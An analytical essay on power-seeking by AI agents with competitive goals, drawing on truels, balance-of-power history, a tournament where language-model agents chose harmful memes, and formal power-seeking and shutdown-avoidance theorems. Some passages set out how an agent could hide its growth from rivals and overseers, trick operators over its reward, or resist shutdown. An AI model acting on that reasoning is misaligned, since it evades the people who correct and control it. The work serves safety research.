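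The same arrangement would restrict a relative goal if the agent's rival were outside the room, because the agent couldn't harm the rival before the comparison ended. If the rival were another program on the same computer, the agent could still have a reason to sabotage it. Cohen and colleagues likewise claim only that any power BoMAI seeks would stay within the room.

Besides a locked door and a short episode, the design requires the agent to have the right beliefs about where its rewards come from. If the agent suspected that its true reward was the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the episode, it would have a reason to trick the operator into arranging that change after leaving the room.

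To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour explanations that need less memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate explanation in which events outside the room affect the current rewards would need more memory than the true one. Given that assumption and a strong enough preference for explanations that need less memory, they prove that BoMAI will probably eventually stop predicting any benefit from outside power.

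The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to expect safe behaviour before then. BoMAI also needs far too much computation to build, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Even a working version might give the operator convincing but wrong answers, or threaten harm outside the room to get rewards. They think such threats would be weak, since the operator could defeat them by leaving the room and doing nothing.

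Isolation also rules out many of the tasks people want agents for. A trading agent has to act in the market while its performance is being measured, so money, information and damage to a rival can all affect its result. Resetting its goal every month would remove its reason to save for the next month, but the agent could still gain from all three during the current one.

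## When gathering resources lowers the chance of winning

In all the formulas for the chance of winning, gaining resources never lowers an agent's chance if everyone else behaves as before. That condition often fails, because other contestants may respond to a stronger agent by attacking it first or joining forces against it. Gathering resources also takes time, and keeping them can take a lot of effort.

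### A three-way duel

*Triple Duel* (Lee, 1999) describes a puzzle in which the best marksman is not the most likely to survive. Smith, Brown and Jones stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle. They draw lots for the firing order, then take turns firing single shots in that order until only one is alive. Each may aim at either rival or miss on purpose. Smith always hits his target, Brown hits 80% of the time and Jones 50%, and all three know this. Stray shots hit nobody.

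The solution starts from the end, when two men are left.

| Who fires first | Against | His chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Brown or Jones | 100% |
| Brown | Smith | 80% |
| Brown | Jones | 8/9 (88.9%) |
| Jones | Smith | 50% |
| Jones | Brown | 5/9 (55.6%) |

The ninths come from duels that can go on for many rounds. If Jones fires first against Brown, he wins with that shot half the time. Otherwise he needs Brown to miss, which happens one time in five and puts Jones back where he started. His chance of winning, q, therefore satisfies q = 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/5 × q), so q = 5/9.

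While all three are alive, each has one best choice:

- Smith shoots Brown. Whoever he spares will fire at him next, and he would rather face the man who hits half the time.
- Brown shoots at Smith. If he killed Jones instead, Smith would kill him with the next shot.
- Jones misses on purpose. If he killed Brown, Smith would kill him. If he killed Smith, Brown would fire next and Jones would survive one time in nine. If he kills nobody, Smith and Brown fight it out and Jones gets the first shot at the survivor, which gives him a chance of at least 50%.

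Since Jones doesn't join in, the only order that matters is whether Smith or Brown fires first, and the two are equally likely. If Smith fires first, he kills Brown, and Jones then has one shot at Smith. If Brown fires first, he has an 80% chance of killing Smith, after which he faces Jones, who fires first. If Brown misses, Smith kills him, and Jones again has one shot at Smith.

| | Smith | Brown | Jones |
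|---|---|---|---|
| Smith fires before Brown | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Brown fires before Smith | 10% | 35.6% | 54.4% |
| Average | 30% | 17.8% | 52.2% |

*The Truel*, which works through all six firing orders, gives the same answers as exact fractions: 27/90, 16/90 and 47/90.

Missing on purpose explains only part of Jones's success. In *A three–way duel*, Grinshpan calculates that if Jones instead shoots at Smith on every turn, he has a 45% chance of winning the same puzzle, compared with 24% and 31% for the other two. Jones still does best because neither of them wants to waste a shot on him.

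Better aim helps Jones only until he becomes a better shot than Brown, because Smith would then shoot him first. Improving his accuracy from 50% to 79% would raise his chance of surviving from 52% to 80%, but improving it to 81% would lower that chance to 7%. Smith would raise his own chance from 30% to 58% if his accuracy dropped to 49%. These changes depend on everyone knowing exactly how accurate the others are. If Jones could keep his practice secret, he would want to be as accurate as possible.

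### How general the duel is

The weakest man's chances depend on the puzzle's rules. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral study a version in which the shooter is chosen at random before every shot. With the same hit rates, Smith survives 29.0% of the time, Brown 34.8% and Jones 36.2%. Jones still does best, though by much less, and Smith now does worst. If the three picked their targets at random, their chances would be proportional to their accuracy (43%, 35% and 22%), as in a Tullock contest with r = 1. The strongest man's disadvantage therefore comes entirely from the others' choice of target.

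Amengual and Toral also find that the strongest player is the favourite over the largest range of hit rates, and that in a league of such three-way duels the best shots win most often. The strongest player's chances depend on how far ahead he is. In the original version with fixed turns, hit rates of 100%, 50% and 20% give him a 60% chance of surviving. Adding more players lowers his chances, since all the others aim at him.

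In Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, three duelists choose their own accuracy one after another. When chance decides who fires, the last to choose does best, by choosing just below 50% after the others have chosen 50% and 100%. When the duelists fire in a fixed order, from least to most accurate, the last to choose also does best, but by choosing 100% after the others have chosen about 20% and 47%. So restraint isn't always the winning choice in a three-way contest, and rivals' restraint can make full strength more attractive.

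### When rivals join forces

Jones and Brown don't need to agree on anything, but in many contests the weaker sides can pool what they have. Suppose an agent and two rivals hold 30 units of resources each, and the rivals combine theirs as soon as the agent pulls ahead. How much this hurts the agent depends on how much luck affects the outcome.

| Agent's units | r = 1, rivals separate or united | r = 2, separate | r = 2, united | Largest total wins, separate | Largest total wins, united |
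|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 47% | 31% | 100% | 0% |
| 70 | 54% | 73% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 120 | 67% | 89% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

When the agent and its two rivals had 30 units each, the agent's chance of winning was 33%. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, the rivals gain nothing by uniting, because the agent's share of all the resources stays the same. With r = 2, if the agent gains ten units and the rivals unite, its chance falls from 33% to 31%, and it needs more than 42 units to have a better chance than it started with. If the largest total always wins, the agent is certain to lose with between 30 and 60 units and certain to win with more than 60.

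A modest lead in resources may give an agent a lower chance of winning than no lead, while a very large lead gives it a better chance than either. An agent that can't gain a very large lead may therefore do better not to seek one.

Balance-of-power theory in international relations predicts that the leading state rarely achieves dominance. Waltz, a defensive realist, wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit*, 1994). Other states respond to a leader by building up their own strength or by forming alliances, which Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* (2024) calls internal and external balancing. Defense Priorities, a think tank that argues for a more restrained US foreign policy, says it is disputed whether seeking global dominance is self-defeating.

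Balance-of-power theory is based mainly on evidence from modern Europe, which it fits fairly well. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested it on eight older or non-European systems of states, from ancient Assyria to early modern East Asia, and found that one power repeatedly came to dominate. According to Oxford University Press's *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), the book's wider survey of more than forty systems over 7,500 years found that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. After one state conquered its rivals and unified China in 221 BC, the old system of competing states never returned.

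Kaufman and colleagues collect several reasons why coalitions fail to form. Every state benefits when somebody stops the leader, so each would rather leave the job to another. Jones does this when he leaves Brown to deal with Smith, which raises Smith's chance of surviving from 24% to 30%. Weaker states may also side with the leader for a share of the gains, which Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit. Others may not know which power is the real threat, or may be so busy resisting an old leader that they help a new one to rise. A leader that sees a coalition coming can also buy off its members one at a time.

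Coalitions also seem to depend on what kind of power the leader has. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that over the last five centuries, states often allied against the strongest power within Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. At sea, greater concentration of power led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader. One would expect this if a big enough lead makes resistance pointless, but Levy and Thompson instead argue that sea powers seem less threatening because they want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

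An ambitious agent should hurry if resistance fades because the leader is too strong to stop, but it should look harmless if resistance fades because the leader threatens nobody's survival. Both explanations appear in the debate about the United States. The political scientist Christopher Layne describes a seemingly ironclad rule that other great powers defeat would-be hegemons. Scholars who favour American primacy reply that the United States' lead is too large for anyone to balance and that other states have no reason to try.

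### Time and upkeep

Gathering resources can lower an agent's chance of winning even if nobody reacts to it. Like Gallow's milk-delivery agent, a competitor loses time when it stops to gather resources. Suppose an agent has ten hours to produce more work than its rival. It starts at 10 units of work an hour, and each hour it spends acquiring computing power adds 2 units to its hourly rate. If it spends no time acquiring, it produces 100 units. If it spends two hours, it produces 8 × 14 = 112. If it spends five, it produces 100 again, and if it spends eight, it produces only 52. Against a rival that will produce 105, the agent wins if it spends one to four hours acquiring and loses if it spends none, or five or more.

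Large holdings may also need guarding. If doubling them quadruples the resources needed to guard them, perhaps because they attract more and better-equipped thieves, an agent might need 250 units to guard 500 and 640 to guard 800. It would then have 250 units left to compete with in the first case and only 160 in the second. Empires face a similar problem. According to the Oxford University Press article, lasting dominance required rulers to avoid overstretch, and China's rulers mostly didn't try to conquer Korea, Vietnam or Japan. Kaufman and colleagues also note that a dominant state's military and economic techniques tend to spread to its rivals, which reduces its lead.

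An agent that could discard its surplus without penalty would avoid the upkeep, so upkeep limits how much the agent keeps more than it discourages the agent from gathering resources. Discarding resources doesn't recover the time spent gathering them, and it protects the agent from hostile rivals only if they can see it happen and believe the resources are gone. Smith can't save himself by firing into the air, because Brown shoots at him over what Smith could do with the next shot.

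### A tournament where harmful choices lost

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which aggressive play was a losing strategy. Ten language-model agents competed as investors in internet memes. In each round, they all read about the same news event, and each chose a meme and an online community to post it in. Posts earned "karma", a score modelled on upvotes, and a leaderboard showed every agent's total. If two agents chose the same community, both earned 30% less.

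Some of the memes were harmful because they contained slurs, mocked people for a disability or their ethnicity, presented invented claims as fact, or encouraged violence. The agents weren't told which memes counted as harmful, but they knew that edgy or offensive ones had a 30% chance of being removed and that removal carried a penalty.

| Final place | Model | Karma | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
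| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 53,231 | 29.2% |
| 6 | Mistral Small 4 | 52,913 | 29.2% |
| 7 | Qwen3-32B | 51,886 | 62.5% |
| 8 | Qwen3-8B | 50,827 | 45.8% |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% |

Sakib and colleagues then replaced the karma each agent got from harmful choices with the average it got from good, harmless memes. Nine of the ten agents would have earned more. Gemma3-27B would have gained 25,048 karma, enough for fourth place if no other agent had changed. But the calculation measures karma rather than rank, and some agent would still have come last if all nine had made the same improvement.

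The scoring rule produces most of this result. A harmless post in the right community earns six times its base value b. A harmful one earns 6b if it stays up and loses 4b if moderators remove it, so at a 30% removal rate it earns 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b on average, half as much as a harmless post with the same base value. Harmful memes had slightly higher base values, but the best harmful option was still worth less than the best harmless one in all 98 events. With a removal rate below about 9%, harmful memes would have been competitive in a typical event. The tournament therefore shows that a strong enough penalty can make harmful choices lose, which follows from the arithmetic. It provides little evidence about whether real markets impose such a penalty. Posting an offensive meme also isn't a way of accumulating power, except in the loose sense that the agents were collecting karma.

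The agents' response to the penalty is more informative, because the scoring rule didn't determine it. In a separate test, raising the stated removal rate from 30% to 50% didn't reduce harmful choices. They rose from 30.3% to 36.4% under neutral instructions and from 40.4% to 42.6% under pressure to survive, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the tournament, agents chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a clean round. Sakib and colleagues take this as further evidence that removal doesn't deter harmful choices, but the comparison is weak because the agents that post the most harmful memes also have the most posts removed.

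Agents below the median score chose harmful memes about as often as those above it, so there is no sign here of the gambling expected from contestants that are behind. In a controlled comparison of three models, telling them to maximise karma aggressively did not lead to more harmful choices. A rule that eliminated agents for missing a target did increase the rate of harmful choices, from 29.6% to 38.8%. The models behaved more like Hobbes's diffident man, who acts out of fear of what he might lose, than like someone who wants to come first.

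### How far these costs restrain an agent

Every drawback in this section is a reason for an agent to be careful about when and how it gains power, but not a reason to stop wanting it. Jones, for example, holds his fire until one rival is dead and then shoots to kill. An agent that expects its rivals to form a coalition against it at 40 units, and expects to be safe above 60, has reason to hide its growth, to pass through that range in one step, or to wait until its rivals have weakened each other. Any of these may be harder for others to notice than steady accumulation.

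The restraint also weakens as the agent gets stronger. In the contest where the largest total wins, two rivals with a combined 60 units can stop an agent with 59 but not one with 61. Great powers, as Mearsheimer describes them, follow this logic when they bid for hegemony at the first chance they get. Tarsney thinks power-seeking is easiest to predict in agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

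Agents with absolute goals face the same drawbacks. Rivals may unite against a firm that only wants a fixed profit, and hoarding delays a milk delivery with or without competitors. The drawbacks therefore don't cancel the extra incentive from a relative goal, although an agent with a bounded absolute goal can more easily keep its resources below the level that provokes rivals.

The goal affects whether everyone can hold back at once. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's observation that a player who passes gives his opponent no reason to shoot back, as far as survival is concerned. Smith, Brown and Jones could all fire into the air forever if each wanted only to stay alive, but if each wants to be the sole survivor, one of them has to start shooting at the others.

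### Making restraint the winning choice

As with sabotage, a penalty deters an agent that cares only about winning if it means that grabbing resources lowers the agent's overall chance of winning. Suppose the agent wins with probability h if it holds back, g if it grabs resources undetected, and c if it grabs them and is caught. Holding back is better if the probability of being caught exceeds (g − h)/(g − c).

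| Chance if it holds back | Chance if undetected | Chance if caught | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0% (disqualified) | above 44% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | above 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% (loses only what it took) | no rate is enough |
| 5% | 50% | 0% (disqualified) | above 90% |

Confiscating the gains isn't enough to deter an agent, because if it ends up no worse off, it might as well try. The last row describes a contestant that is far behind, which is very hard to deter because it has so little to lose.

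The punishment also has to remain possible after the agent has grabbed the resources. Disqualification doesn't deter an agent that has become strong enough to ignore the referee, so others must detect the grab while they can still act on it. Holding back also has to be safe. Smith gains nothing by promising not to shoot, since Brown can't rely on the promise. Smith would have to damage his own pistol in front of the other two and let them check it.

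## What the formal power-seeking theorems establish about relative goals

The argument about rivals assumes that the agent wants to win. The formal power-seeking theorems instead concern what an agent would probably do if its goal could be almost anything. They show that most goals favour keeping options open or gathering resources. This doesn't prove that a competitive agent will seek power, because a statement about most goals can be false of any particular one, including the goal of winning.

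### Why most goals favour the branch with more endings

The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent acting step by step. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent's action in each state determines which state comes next, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns each state a number. The agent adds up the rewards it collects, with later ones counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes this total.

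Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left takes it to state A, where it stays for good. Going right takes it to a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there for good. The agent is so patient that only its final state matters.

The rewards 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In six of them, A gets the 0.9, so going left is optimal. In the other 18, the highest reward is at B, C or D, so going right is optimal. Any four different numbers give the same split. So if the rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous range, going right is optimal three quarters of the time.

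Turner and colleagues prove their result by rearranging rewards. Take any reward function that makes going left optimal and swap the rewards of A and B. The highest reward is now at B, so going right is optimal. Each left-favouring arrangement has its own right-favouring partner, so left-favouring arrangements can't outnumber right-favouring ones. The same reasoning works in larger environments when the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of those after another, given some conditions on how else the agent could reach those states. "Most" reward functions then favour the action with more possible futures, in the sense that at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the other. One swap guarantees only this, but in the fork A could also swap with C or D, which makes the ratio three to one.

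Their definition of power measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s, given R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

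The result applies to shutdown because being switched off, like A, is an end state. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player is about to run into a ghost, continuing leads to one "game over" state, while turning away keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes reachable. Most reward functions favour turning away, even though most of them differ greatly from the game's usual score.

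An optimal action can still lead to less power than an alternative. In one small example environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions.

The theorem assumes an optimal agent, and real agents are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) presents an extension, developed with Prasad Tadepalli, to a wide range of "parametrically retargetable" procedures. Roughly, these are procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function. Suppose the agent at the fork reaches its favourite end state only 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Across all 24 arrangements, it still ends up in A only a quarter of the time. An agent that turns left whatever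 its rewards are isn't retargetable, so the extension doesn't apply to it.

The extension also puts a lower bound on how strong the tendency is. The share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. Going right at the fork would be optimal for nine tenths of random goals if the junction led to nine end states instead of three.

### A model with resources in it

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly, whereas nothing at the fork is a resource in the ordinary sense. The paper divides the universe into regions, each with its own state, and the agent allocates its resources among them. The agent's options in a region depend on the resources it allocates there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent values the final state of each region separately and adds up these values.

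Their theorems concern regions the agent cares little about. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for such a region that returns at least the resources it uses, as when solar panels return the energy it took to build them. If the extra resources from a cheap lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without that region's resources, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This holds even if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

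In a small example based on their "Bit Universe", each region contains bits set to 0 or 1. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and changing a bit from 0 to 1 takes one unit. Suppose an agent wants as many 1s as possible in a region that contains 0, 0, 0, and doesn't care about a second region that contains 0, 1, 1. Using only the first region, it can burn one bit to change another, which gives it a single 1. If it burns all three bits in the second region instead, it can change all three bits in the first to 1s. It would still burn them all if it valued each 1 in the second region at 0.4 and each 1 in the first at 1, because leaving the two 1s alone would give it a total of at most 2.8 instead of 3.

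In this model, an agent trades with others only while it gains more by trading than by taking by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to answer writers who expect intelligent machines to cooperate with people or ignore them. They think it is reasonable to expect cooperation only if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

The model assumes that more resources never hurt the agent, because they only add to what it can do. This is plausible when the agent has no rivals, but it is false in the three-way duel, where Jones's chance of surviving drops sharply when his aim becomes better than Brown's. The model covers other agents only if the agent can already predict how they will respond. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave the case of equally powerful agents competing for resources to later work.

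### One known goal and many unknown ones

The theorems and the argument about rivals need different assumptions and reach different conclusions.

| | Turner and colleagues | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Argument about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Could be any rearrangement of the rewards | Any goal whose value adds up across regions | Winning |
| The environment | One action's possible futures include a copy of another's | Some actions produce more resources than they use, and resources never hurt | More resources raise the chance of winning |
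| Other agents | Only as part of the environment | Only as part of the environment | At least one rival, whose losses help the agent |
| The conclusion | Most goals favour keeping more futures open | The agent takes useful resources from regions it cares little about | This agent keeps gaining from resources and from rivals' losses |

The fork theorem doesn't imply anything about winning. Suppose A is the state in which the agent has secured victory, and B, C and D are three ways of finishing second. An agent that wants to win goes left, to the state with less power. AlphaGo made a similar choice when it settled for a safe half-point win. Three quarters of the rearranged goals would make the agent go right, but they are goals such as finishing second in one particular way.

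The argument about rivals doesn't imply the theorem either. It shows that resources help an agent beat a rival, which doesn't establish anything about an agent that wants to deliver milk. The argument also doesn't require any symmetry in the environment. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make their strongest result hard to apply, because one set of futures then has no exact copy inside another. The argument about rivals applies to a Tullock contest as long as the agent's chance of winning rises with its effort.

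The two lines of reasoning can lead to opposite actions. Turner and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. For most goals, it is better not to break the vase straight away, because the robot can't undo the damage and would lose options. But if the vase is a rival's entry in a contest, an agent that wants to win has a reason to break it.

An agent can also benefit from giving up options. Suppose a seller would accept any price above 5,000 units for a car, and a buyer would pay up to 10,000. If the buyer makes a binding public promise to pay no more than 5,001, the seller does best to accept that price. The buyer now has fewer options but gets almost all of the gain from the deal. A promise like this works only because another agent responds to it.

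The model of regions fits some relative goals better than others. An agent that wants to maximize the difference between its total and its rival's can value its own region positively and its rival's negatively, then add the two. An agent that cares only about finishing ahead can't do this, because the value of another unit depends on how many the rival has. We can avoid this problem by treating both competitors' holdings as a single region. The theorem then covers third parties' resources, and it implies that an agent that wants to win will take them if they make a better result possible. It has no implications for whether the agent should attack its rival, because both competitors' holdings are inside the same region.

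The word "power" causes part of the confusion. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes three meanings. "Resource control power" is control over things that matter to people, such as money, iron or other people's decisions. An agent has "goal robust" power when it is well placed to achieve one fixed goal whatever happens, like a chess player who controls the centre of the board. It has "goal agnostic" power when an observer who doesn't know its goal would think it likely to succeed.

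In these terms, the fork theorem is about goal-agnostic power and the argument about rivals is about goal-robust power. Neither kind of power has to involve the control that people worry about. Levinstein and Rushing imagine an agent that wants a hundred thousand followers on Twitter. It could become famous first, get rich and pay people to follow it, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force everyone to follow it. The best plan depends on its abilities. What helps an agent win also varies from contest to contest. Control of the centre helps in chess but is useless in trading, where money helps a great deal. Whether a competitive agent seeks resources that people need therefore depends on the contest.

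### Gallow's three weaker biases

Gallow examines an agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. If the agent makes only a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one. Suppose that going right at the fork led to B, C or D by chance, with no further choice. A random goal would then be as likely to favour left as right. The number of endings on the right matters only because the agent can choose among them afterwards.

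Gallow finds that even an agent with random desires has three biases. It leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. The third bias agrees with the result at the fork. The first can be mild. In an example with three actions, the one that leaves least to chance has a 38% chance of being the best, and the one that leaves most to chance has a 29% chance.

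He argues that none of these is a bias towards resources or survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette offers more later choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to choose it, although it may kill the agent. A world without people might also offer the agent fewer choices, because other agents tend to force it to make decisions.

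Most of this criticism doesn't affect a win-probability goal, since nobody has to guess what such an agent wants. But the goal doesn't reproduce all of Gallow's biases. An agent that is ahead wants to leave less to chance, whereas one that is far behind with little time left wants to leave more. Extra choices are worth having only if one of them might improve the agent's chance of winning. The bias towards keeping its desires probably carries over, because an agent that stopped wanting to win would usually be less likely to win.

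### Why no single scale of power exists

Tarsney uses "lotteries" to mean the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about. In his simplest sense of power, one position confers more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and some more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If its set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller set in every direction, every agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it. Tarsney adds that such an agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that position.

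This last result covers the goal of maximizing the probability of winning, so the general theory does apply to a particular competitor. Even the simpler sense is enough in a Tullock contest where the rival's effort is fixed. With an extra unit that it may leave unused, the agent can still choose any chance of winning it had before, or a slightly higher one. An agent that wants to win prefers to have the unit, and one that wants to lose is indifferent. But if getting the unit provokes a coalition, the agent loses some of its earlier options, and neither having the unit nor going without it offers every option that the other does.

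Tarsney proves that such gaps are unavoidable. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make its favourite outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving the favourite a 25% chance and the others 8.3% each. The table applies his example to a contest.

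| Outcomes in which the agent wins | Chance with the first ability | Chance with the second ability |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten | 100% | 91.7% |
| One of the ten | 11.1% | 25% |

An agent that wins in all outcomes but one prefers the position that makes the losing outcome least likely, while an agent that wins in only one outcome prefers the position that makes that outcome most likely. A measure of power that ignores agents' goals can't predict both choices, so no ranking of all positions by power can always predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

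This is a serious limit on predicting unknown goals, but we can still predict an agent that wants to win. Once we know which outcomes count as victories, we can rank any two positions by the chance of winning they offer. The proof does show that an agent with this goal doesn't always choose "more power". Both rows of the table describe such agents, and they want different kinds of power because one is ahead and the other is behind.

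Tarsney finds power-seeking easier to predict when an agent could get close to absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option could be better than absolute power for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever it values. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent already expects a very good result or would have to give up a lot in the attempt. He thinks the general argument for power-seeking is much weaker in a world of many powerful agents, where none can come close to absolute power and seeking it is risky.

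Many absolute goals give an agent no reason to care whether it is the second or third most powerful, but a goal of finishing first does. But an agent that wants to win doesn't need total power. For example, a trading agent whose rival can no longer catch up is certain to win, even if it controls only its own account.

### From power-seeking to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether theorems like these support the claim that artificial agents will permanently disempower humanity. Like Gallow, he separates the claim that things such as money would help many agents from the claim that agents would pursue them. He also distinguishes a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents would pursue these things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks arguments for catastrophe need this stronger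 claim and that the theorems don't establish it.

One of his objections is that Turner and colleagues argue mainly that agents will resist shutdown. Shutdown resistance would matter if an agent were already trying to disempower people, but it doesn't show that the agent would try. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents accumulate resources at others' expense. They state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

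The same gap exists in the argument about rivals. A trader that aims to maximize its probability of winning has a reason to weaken another trader. It has a reason to disempower humanity only if people threaten its victory or hold something it needs to win, and if the attempt would improve its chances. How much power is useful also depends on the rules, the length of the contest and the strength of the rival, which the goal alone doesn't determine.

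A second objection, which Thorstad calls the Dreamland Problem, replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep, for example. If A at the fork became nine such states, going left would be optimal for nine twelfths of random goals. By the same counting that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would now choose to count sheep. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all nine states equally, but then Dreamland counts as a single end state again, and the share of goals that favor going left falls back to a quarter. The prediction therefore depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes.

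This objection doesn't affect the argument about rivals, which doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes. If entering Dreamland means abandoning the contest, the agent loses no matter which of the nine ways to count sheep it chooses. So Dreamland wouldn't work as a safety measure for an agent that cares only about winning, unless it had already won.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Training, like upbringing, makes some values much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by acknowledging that designers usually try to specify good reward functions and that some rearrangements may be likelier than others.

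A win-probability goal needs no rearranging, so the objection doesn't apply to it directly. But the objection does raise the question of whether an agent told to win cares about nothing else, which the argument about rivals can't settle. Thorstad could use the money from robbing a bank, but he wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a model would act during a contest, but it does illustrate that an agent instructed to pursue one goal may also weigh others, each of which could be a reason not to do whatever wins.

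### When several agents seek power

Turner and colleagues define power for a single agent, and they acknowledge that they don't formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. It doesn't always do so. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so deferential that any of them could get a different topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has less because the others have it too. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way.

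Jacob Stavrianos and Turner extended the definition of power to games with several players. A player's power is the best expected payoff it could get if the others kept to their current strategies, averaged over its possible goals. They studied constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. Two agents play such a game if each cares only about winning, because their chances of winning add up to 1.

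Suppose these two agents each have a budget of 200 units in a Tullock contest with r = 1, and each currently spends 50. Each wins half the time, but either could win 80% of the time by spending its whole budget while the other stayed at 50. Each therefore has a power of 0.8, for a total of 1.6. If both spend everything, neither can raise its chance of winning above 50%, so each has a power of 0.5, for a total of 1.

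In any constant-sum game, a player's power, meaning its best available payoff, is at least as large as its actual payoff, so total power can't be less than the constant sum. The two are equal only at a Nash equilibrium. When play moves from one equilibrium to another, any power one side gains is therefore lost by the other. For example, raising one side's budget from 200 to 300 changes the powers from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4. Agents that maximise their own payoff can both gain power. If the prize doubles from 100 to 200, each agent's equilibrium payoff rises from 25 to 50.

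Agents with unrelated goals can also come into conflict. Suppose two agents each want to end up at one of three sites. Each values the sites at random, independently of the other, and neither cares where the other ends up. There is one truck. The agent that has it can reach all three sites, and the other must stay at its home site. Under the earlier definition, with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent has a power of 3/4 with the truck and 1/2 without it. Each agent wants the truck unless its home is already its favourite site, which happens a third of the time. Both therefore want it in four ninths of cases.

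In simulations where a human and a more capable AI moved around small grids, the two also tended on average to compete for positions that were useful for many goals, even when their final goals weren't in competition. Related simulations with a single agent suggest one reason. A short-sighted agent finds many local junctions in a maze about equally useful, while a far-sighted agent has the most power in a few central cells. Several far-sighted agents sharing a maze are therefore more likely to want the same cells. Because these environments are simple and their rewards are drawn at random, the simulations are better evidence that such conflict can arise than of how common it would be elsewhere.

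Directly opposed goals create a further conflict that doesn't depend on both agents needing the same thing. Suppose the second agent's only goal is to keep the first from reaching its favourite site. It then wants to take the truck whenever the first agent needs it, which is two thirds of the time, even though it has nowhere to go itself. Destroying the truck would serve it equally well, whereas agents with unrelated goals would never gain from doing so. A second truck would end the conflict between agents with unrelated goals, but with opposed goals the second agent would have reason to destroy both.

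## Whether a bounded absolute goal removes the incentive

An agent may have a lasting reason to gather resources even if its goal has a maximum and involves no rival. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. He argued that it might never stop, because it could always assign some probability to having hallucinated the paperclips or to having false memories of making them. It could become slightly more certain of success by checking again, or by getting more computers to do the checking.

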